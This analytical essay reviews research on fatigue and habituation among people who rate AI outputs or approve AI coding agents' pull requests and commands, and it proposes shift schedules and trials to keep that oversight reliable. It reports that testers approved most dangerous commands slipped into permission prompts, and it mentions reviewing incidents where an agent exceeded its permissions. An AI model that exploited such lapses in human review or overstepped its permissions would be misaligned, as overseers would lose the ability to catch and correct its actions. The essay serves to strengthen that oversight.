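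The majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when the panels came from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The published figure of 18.6% is close to 28 out of 150, so it may be the sum of both counts, although only the first describes filtering out inconsistent raters.

The measure also makes some careful raters look less consistent. A rater might sensibly give 5 to a question about protecting one's own data and 95 to a request for help with stalking, but if both requests belong to the privacy theme, the gap counts towards inconsistency. The more consistent half rated requests as more harmful by 13 points on average, which may mean they treated whole themes as dangerous.

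Other results in the paper are better evidence that individual raters contradict themselves. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain such gaps, because the gaps persist among raters who passed attention checks. But passing only required choosing a score within a given range, which a tired person could still do.

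Li and colleagues' data would allow a direct test of fatigue, because each rater saw the requests in a different random order. If fatigue caused the contradictions, equivalent requests should receive more similar scores when both came early than when one or both came late. The test would cover only a short session, though, since the median participant finished the task, including questionnaires and a break, in 65 minutes.

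Raters can also be inconsistent because they misunderstand the task, which affects their ratings from the start of a shift. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes people who had to check conversations against several definitions of harm but chose only the closest category. For example, they labeled some conversations as financial harm without also considering non-violent crime.

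In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), 19 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations in two phases, and 11 of them contradicted their own earlier ratings at least ten times. Fatigue could have caused this, but so could forgetting, a change of mind or a vague question.

### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

AI coding agents can write a change to a program and submit it as a pull request, a proposal that a person can review before merging it into the shared code. A reviewer on GitHub, which hosts much of this work, can approve the change, ask for revisions, or comment without doing either.

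*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people become less strict as they review more agent-written code. It covers 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months in 2025. The researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, and also divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience.

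| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change, by half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change, first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for revisions, first and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from submission to review, by half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

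Of the reviewers, 52% approved more in their later half, 28% approved less, and the rest didn't change. The comparison by halves is safer than the one by tenths because it compares each reviewer with themselves. The paper is unclear about how Yu and colleagues formed the tenths. If they ranked all the reviews by position in each reviewer's sequence, the last tenth would come only from the busiest reviewers, who may always have approved more.

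The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer raises two points in separate reviews and then approves the pull request, that counts as one approval in three reviews. If the reviewer raises both points in the same review, it counts as one in two. Approval rates can therefore rise because reviewers and agents settle problems in fewer rounds, even if the same changes are approved.

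### What the controls rule out

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise:

- **Calendar time.** For each of 343 reviewers, they estimated how approval changed with the number of reviews completed and with the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. This suggests that experience matters more, but the two increase together for every reviewer. With a median of only 17 reviews per person, individual estimates are very rough.
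- **Size of the change.** The median pull request stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't approving more because agents had begun to submit smaller changes. A change of the same size can still be simpler or better written.
- **Human-written code.** In January 2025, reviewers in the same repositories (shared code collections) approved agents' code in 30.7% of reviews and people's code in 37.8%. By June, the rate for people's code had dropped to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' code. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about everything.

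The comparison with human-written code is the most informative, but the same contrast would appear if the agents had improved. Developers may also have begun to give agents routine work and keep the difficult changes for themselves. Approval rates would then rise for agents' code and fall for human-written code, even if reviewers had not changed their standards.

Another check looked at people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. Approval rose by 9 to 10 points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin. It fell for Cursor, but that result is based on only ten reviewers. The similar increases across three agents suggest a change in the reviewers rather than an unusual improvement in one product. However, all four agents received updates during 2025, so the code they wrote may have improved at the same time.

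### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for their results. Reviewers may have learned from good experiences that they can trust the agents. A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval. Or reviewers may have become habituated, inspecting less because so many earlier changes caused no trouble. The researchers favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more.

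The fall in comments adds little to the evidence, because the rise in approvals could explain almost all of it. The share of reviews that were not approvals fell from 72.1% in the first tenth to 57.6% in the last. If approvals contained no comments on specific lines, the other reviews in the first tenth must have averaged 1.40 such comments each. At that average, comments per review would fall to 0.81 by the last tenth, very close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found. Even if each approval contained 0.3 comments, the rise in approvals would explain about two-thirds of the fall.

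This also weakens their finding that comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most. To show that reviewers inspected less, the researchers would need to compare approvals with earlier approvals, or measure how long reviewers had the code open.

The longer delay is consistent with a growing backlog, but it mostly measures how long pull requests wait before review. A reviewer who opens a pull request after 13 hours and studies it for 20 minutes has a longer delay than one who approves it unread after three hours. If backlog pushed reviewers towards approval, longer delays should go with more approvals. Yu and colleagues found only a weak association between the two, which could be due to chance.

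Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, so it is hard to rule out that reviewers trusted the code more because it had improved. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. That seems too strict, because it is reasonable to spend less time checking work that has become more reliable.

To see why quality matters, suppose a reviewer receives 100 changes, approves all the sound ones, and at first catches 80% of the faulty ones.

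| Situation | Faulty changes submitted | Faulty changes caught | Changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 24 | 76 | 6 |
| Later, with better code | 20 | 16 | 84 | 4 |
| Later, with less scrutiny | 30 | 16 | 84 | 14 |

In both later situations, approvals rise from 76 to 84 and the reviewer objects to 16 changes. The two situations differ only in the faults the reviewer missed. Researchers could look for these faults by having rested experts re-examine a random sample of approved changes from early and late in each reviewer's experience.

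The study also tracks changes over months, so it would miss a daily decline that disappears overnight. Public review records contain timestamps, so researchers could compare a person's first reviews of the day with later ones. But many open-source contributors have no set finishing time, which would make an end-of-shift effect hard to identify.

### Twice the output, with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines workload using a software company's private records. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

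| Measure | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. This fits a limit on time better than habituation, because reviewers kept up the same amount of detailed work and handled the extra volume more quickly. However, an approval without comment can still follow a careful reading.

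Reviewers were not easier on AI-authored code at any given time. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. They were as likely as others to be reviewed by a human. The thinner review seems to have affected all the company's code, whereas Yu and colleagues found that approval rose only for agents' code.

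Despite the thinner review, the available signs of quality did not decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. If reviewers had begun approving everything, one would expect that share to fall.

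These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they might not show a slower decline. A fault may go unnoticed for months, and developers may fix it without formally reverting the original change. When a company doubles its code output, recent changes make up a larger share of the total, and their problems have had less time to appear. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, outages or code that becomes harder to maintain.

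Other studies have reached different conclusions about how much scrutiny AI-written code gets. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Yu and colleagues counted only reviews, so their study leaves out the changes that got the least scrutiny.

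### Approving an agent's commands

Some developers also approve an agent's actions while it works. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can ask permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

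A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they do push back on some questions. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

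Because the correct answers were known, this is direct evidence that testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. However, they missed about 83% even early on, so a long session can't explain most of the misses. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had less to lose from a bad command. Anthropic ran the study to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

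The cause of the decline within sessions is also uncertain. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, meaning that people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. That is closer to habituation than to tiredness. The prevalence effect could also produce the decline, because dangerous commands are rare. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic randomised when the command appeared, the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomising when the dangerous command appears and giving half the testers a break just before it.

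## Overlapping shifts, breaks and other schedule changes

When raters get worse late in the day, a schedule change helps only if it addresses the cause. A longer break does little for a reviewer who is hurrying to catch a train, and overlapping shifts don't help much if reviewers are worn out by noon.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Best evidence so far | Did people judge an AI system's work? |
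|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping shifts | Rushing to finish open cases | Records from one emergency department | No |
| Short breaks | Fatigue and boredom | Experiment with crowd workers | No |
| Shorter shifts or sessions | Fatigue | Comparison of four schedules for test scorers | No |
| More time off between shifts | Fatigue | Records from 35 hospitals | No |
| Mixing the order of items | Drift that looks like a difference between systems | Arithmetic | No |
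| Raters who share batches | Strict and lenient raters who make quality seem to change | Records from one company | Yes |
| Assigning items by tiredness | Fatigue | Simulation | No |
| Daily cap on items | Haste and overload | A legal rule for laboratory staff, not an experiment | No |

### When overlap helps

No published trial appears to have tested overlapping shifts among people who rate AI outputs, so the case for trying them depends on how closely that work resembles the work of the emergency physicians Chan studied. Those physicians ordered extra tests and admitted more patients in the last hour of a shift only when it overlapped with the next shift by an hour or less.

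Those physicians' cases took a long time and were hard to hand over. A rater who compares two chatbot answers in a couple of minutes will finish a few minutes late at most, and if she leaves a pair unfinished, the next rater can start it again with almost no time lost. She may still be impatient to leave, but an extra colleague doesn't let her leave any sooner. If she rates poorly in her last hour, her employer can end the shift an hour earlier and save that hour's pay.

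Long reviews are a better fit. Someone who checks several hours of a coding agent's work, or reconstructs an incident in which an agent exceeded its permissions, gradually learns which actions led to which. Reviewers leave much of this out of their notes, so a colleague who took over would have to read the logs again. A reviewer who opens such a case ninety minutes before the end of her shift has a reason to settle for the first plausible explanation.

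Shifts have to overlap by about as long as a review takes, so that the current reviewer can finish a case instead of handing it over. If nine in ten reviews take less than two hours, the next reviewer should arrive two hours before the current one may leave, and the current one should take no new cases once the next one arrives. A half-hour overlap would only give them time to discuss the handover.

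Some long reviews can also wait, unlike a patient with chest pain. A reviewer who can put a pull request aside at five and return to it in the morning has little reason to rush, though she will need some time to recall where she left off. Overlapping shifts are therefore most useful where a delay could do harm, for example when a reviewer has to decide whether to shut down an agent that is still running.

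### What an hour of overlap has to save

Suppose an hour of overlap costs $60 in pay and keeps the error rate on two late cases at 5% instead of 10%. This prevents 0.1 errors on average, so the overlap saves money if an error costs more than $60/0.1, or $600. The threshold is lower when there are more late cases or when the error rate would otherwise rise further.

| Rise in error rate that overlap prevents | One late case | Two late cases | Five late cases |
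|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $6,000 | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| 5 percentage points | $1,200 | $600 | $240 |
| 10 percentage points | $600 | $300 | $120 |

An overlooked security hole in a payment system could easily cost more than any of these amounts, but a clumsy variable name would cost far less.

The $60 estimate is also pessimistic, because both reviewers can do useful work during the overlap. If the outgoing reviewer spends 40 minutes of the hour finishing cases that someone would have to finish anyway, the overlap costs only $20, and the threshold for two late cases falls to $200. The rise in errors is harder to estimate, since no study has measured it for reviewers of AI agents' work.

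### Short breaks

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested short breaks with 270 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether database entries referred to the same thing, or identified the subjects of images. Some worked without interruption, some occasionally got a comic to read, and some occasionally got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds. Each combination of task and break condition had 30 workers, with at least an hour of work available.

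The researchers mainly measured how long people chose to stay, and they report the results as regression coefficients. If the regression counted the tasks each person completed, the coefficients imply the averages below. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from no break.

| Task | No break | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16* | 25* |
| Matching database entries | 13 | 17 | 36* |
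| Identifying images | 48 | 22* | 71 |

With the game, people kept rating articles for longer but stopped rating images sooner. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that the game distracted people from the image task, which they could do quickly and with little effort. Each group had only 30 people, though, so a few who stayed to the end could strongly influence the averages.

Breaks made no significant difference to speed or accuracy, but they may still have relieved tiredness. Workers without breaks stopped after about five articles, probably before they were tired, while those with breaks did several times as many and were about as accurate.

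*And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) is a later, longer study of such diversions. According to kksgandhi's reading notes, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, the diversions were either a dice game or an instalment of a story, appeared about every ten minutes, and could be skipped. They again had no effect on accuracy. The study used the same three tasks, and retention on the Wikipedia task again rose by about 20%, so some of the results may come from the same workers.

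People on a fixed shift can't leave when they get bored, so their employer gains nothing from better retention. But a bored rater who has to stay may stop reading carefully, and even a tiny improvement in care could justify a short break. A 30-second break every ten minutes takes up 5% of working time. For closely matched answers, raising the share of pairs that raters judge carefully from 80% to 82% would recover the information lost to the breaks. Measured accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point, far too little for an experiment with 30 people per group to detect.

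Longer rest has slightly better support. TOEFL raters did best when they scored for six hours in three two-hour sessions. However, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour detected about as many simulated weapons as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Breaks may matter less when people can stop whenever they like, as the crowd workers studied by Hata and colleagues could.

### Time off between shifts

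Hospital staff wash their hands less often as a shift goes on. Hengchen Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, studied 4,157 caregivers at 35 hospitals and more than 13.7 million occasions on which they should have washed their hands. They estimate that compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift, and by more when the work was intense. PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, reports that compliance was below half even in the first hour, at about 43%, and was about 35% in the last.

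Either tiredness or a wish to leave on time could explain why compliance fell during a shift. But staff also complied more after a longer gap between shifts, which points to tiredness, because a wish to leave would disappear at the start of any new shift, however long the gap. The drop during a shift and the recovery after a longer gap were also larger among people who had worked more hours in the previous week.

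People who had ended their last shift with low compliance gained most from a longer gap between shifts. Some would have improved anyway, since a more typical shift often follows an unusually bad one, but that would not explain why the length of the gap mattered. The gaps were not random, though, and staff with longer gaps may have had easier jobs or fewer night shifts.

Handwashing takes no judgement, so the study provides little evidence about whether a tired rater can still tell a good answer from a bad one. It is more relevant to steps that a rater knows she should take but can skip, such as opening a cited source, scrolling to the end of a log or running the tests that come with a code change. Rating software can record these steps without anyone knowing the correct rating. A manager could then check whether raters skip more of them late in a shift and fewer after a longer rest. Very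 long gaps between shifts have a drawback, though, because GRE raters became less accurate the more days they had spent away from scoring.

### The order of items

Suppose a rater's scores rise by 1 point per hour regardless of what she is rating, an increase close to the one among Bing's judges. She scores system A's answers in the first four hours of her shift and system B's in the next four. On average, she scores A's answers two hours into the shift, which adds 2 points, and B's six hours in, which adds 6. B therefore ends up 4 points ahead even if the two systems are equally good.

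If she scores the answers in random order, both systems gain 4 points on average and the gap disappears. A single random order can still favour one system by chance. The leftover gap is typically about 0.3 points with 100 answers from each system, and about 1 point with ten long answers from each. If she instead pairs the answers and randomises only which system comes first in each pair, the gap with ten answers from each falls to about 0.1 points.

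A random order does not stop the drift. If the developer compares today's average with last month's, when shifts were shorter, the difference may still come from the schedule. Random ordering also fails when tiredness affects the systems' ratings differently. A rater who skims more as the day goes on may miss mistakes mainly in longer answers, which would help the system that writes longer answers regardless of the order in which they are rated.

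Changing the order can serve other purposes too, such as sending food inspectors to the worst kitchens first or having a second reader go through a batch of mammograms in reverse order.

### Who rates which items

Differences between raters can be much larger than any change over a shift. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied ratings of Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. They used a checklist of nine topics, such as whether the agent interrupted the candidate, how long it took to reply and whether the video froze. The researchers combined the nine scores into one index.

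An interview's batch explained 1.4% of the variation in the index, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May, scored about half of each later batch and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

B's arrival hid most of an improvement in the agent. Between 9 May and 10 August, the average score rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, but Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.48 after adjusting for who had scored each interview. B had scored 43% of the August batch, which lowered its average by 0.34 (43% of 0.79). They also checked A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, and these rose too.

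The same thing could happen within a day. If B usually worked evenings and A worked mornings, evening scores would be much lower even if neither ever got tired. To separate fatigue from strictness, a manager needs each rater to work at both times, or at least to compare each rater's late scores with their own early ones.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every score A gives would not solve the problem. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays in the agent's replies, but the two nearly agreed about the structure of the conversation. B was more lenient about the worst failures, flagging 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%. Zhang and Esposito point out that reviewers disagreed most when judging a matter of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, and least when they only had to record an event, such as a frozen picture.

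They recommend that at least one rater work on every batch and that two raters score some of the same items in each. They call this overlapping raters, but it means double rating rather than overlapping shifts. In their own data, reviewers scored different interviews from the same batch, so the estimated gap between A and B is right only if their interviews were equally difficult. Double rating removes that assumption because both people judge the same recordings. It can also be more precise. If half of the random variation in scores comes from the interviews themselves, 50 recordings scored by both people measure the gap as precisely as 100 scored by A and a different 100 scored by B, provided each person's remaining errors are independent.

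The gap between raters A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, more than chance would explain, so double rating has to continue for as long as the ratings do. Double rating also can't reveal a change that affects both raters at once, so check items are needed to detect one. The company paid its raters an average of $7,806 a month for this work, so scoring a tenth of the recordings twice would have added only about $780 a month.

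Zhang and Esposito also assess whether the whole rating programme was worth its cost, using a break-even calculation much like the one for overlap. By September, candidates were filing about 428 fewer complaints a month than expected. At a cost to the company of $100 per complaint, the programme would break even if it caused 18% of that reduction. The records can't show how much it did cause, because the company had no comparable unevaluated agent.

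### Choosing raters by how tired they are

Software could also give each item to whoever is freshest. The simulated system in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* chose raters by past accuracy, mood and fatigue. When each level of fatigue reduced a rater's accuracy by 2%, it obtained about 37% more correct labels than a system that used past accuracy alone. When the reduction was 4%, it obtained about 42% more. The models trained on those labels improved much less, by 2.5% and 3.7%. The items came from standard data sets, such as wines, tumours and handwritten digits, and were not AI outputs.

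The large gain in correct labels is probably due in large part to a weak comparison, a system that looks only at past accuracy and so keeps choosing the few people with the best records. The simulation had 30 raters, who together produced 408 labels in two periods of the working day. A rater began to tire after 50 labels and reached a new level of fatigue with every 20 more. Someone who did all 408 labels would reach level 18 and, at 2% per level, lose 36% of their accuracy if the losses simply add up.

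If the ten most accurate raters had instead taken turns, each would have done about 41 labels and none would have tired. The simulation did not include such a rotation, so it can't show whether tracking mood and fatigue is better than sharing out the work. Taking turns is also less intrusive than measuring raters' pupils and heart rates, which the dissertation proposes for future versions.

### Legal limits on workload

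US law limits the workload of cytology screeners, who check microscope slides, often of cervical smears, for abnormal cells. Congress tightened the rules for laboratories in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked screeners were missing cancers. Federal regulations allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50.

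The limit applies to the person, so a screener's count doesn't restart at a second laboratory. It is a maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. They must also set a limit for each screener based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

A cap like this mainly prevents haste. It doesn't help a screener who reads slowly but is exhausted by the eighth hour, and it doesn't separate the effect of time worked from that of time left in the shift. It would suit content moderators better than raters of chatbot answers, which vary widely in length. A rater could reach a cap of 100 comparisons in an hour if the answers were one line long, but not in two days if they were long reports. A limit on hours, or a minimum time per thousand words, would make more sense for these raters. Crowd workers who rate for several companies would also need a limit on their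 combined work, but no company can see all the hours they work.

### A trial that separates time worked from time left

A manager can find out whether raters are tired or eager to leave by varying the start and the finish of their shifts independently. Suppose the trial compares ratings made between 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. under four schedules:

| | Leaves at 3 p.m. | Leaves at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at noon | 3-hour shift | 6-hour shift |
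| Starts at 9 a.m. | 6-hour shift | 9-hour shift |

Everyone makes the test ratings at the same time of day. Comparing the rows shows the effect of three more hours of work, and comparing the columns shows the effect of being about to leave. The two six-hour shifts differ in both respects, so a manager who compared only those two could not separate the two effects.

Each rater works all four schedules on different days, in random order. This keeps strict and lenient raters from distorting the comparison and gives everyone the same total pay. Raters learn their finishing time before they start, because they can hurry towards the finish only if they know when it is. Everyone takes the same 15-minute break at 1:30 p.m., so nobody enters the test hour at the end of an unusually long session. Software assigns the items at random and records any that a rater skips.

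The test hour contains five bad check items and five good ones, hidden among the ordinary work. Twenty raters would judge 400 bad items over their four days, with 200 of the 400 under each start time and 200 under each finishing time. That is enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share they catch. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 70 raters, and more if raters' accuracy varies from day to day. Testing whether tired raters are especially likely to rush at the end takes about four times as many ratings as measuring either effect alone.

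If raters do worse only after the earlier start, the manager should try shorter shifts or more rest. If they do worse only when they are about to leave, more rest is unlikely to help. For long reviews, the next step is then to test overlap directly. The next reviewer would arrive two hours before the current one is allowed to leave on randomly chosen days, and when she leaves on the other days. Detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% requires about 435 late cases from days with an overlap and 435 from days without. A team of ten, each reviewing two late cases per shift, would need almost nine weeks to reach that number. Rested reviewers would then have to re-examine all 870 cases without knowing which days had an overlap.
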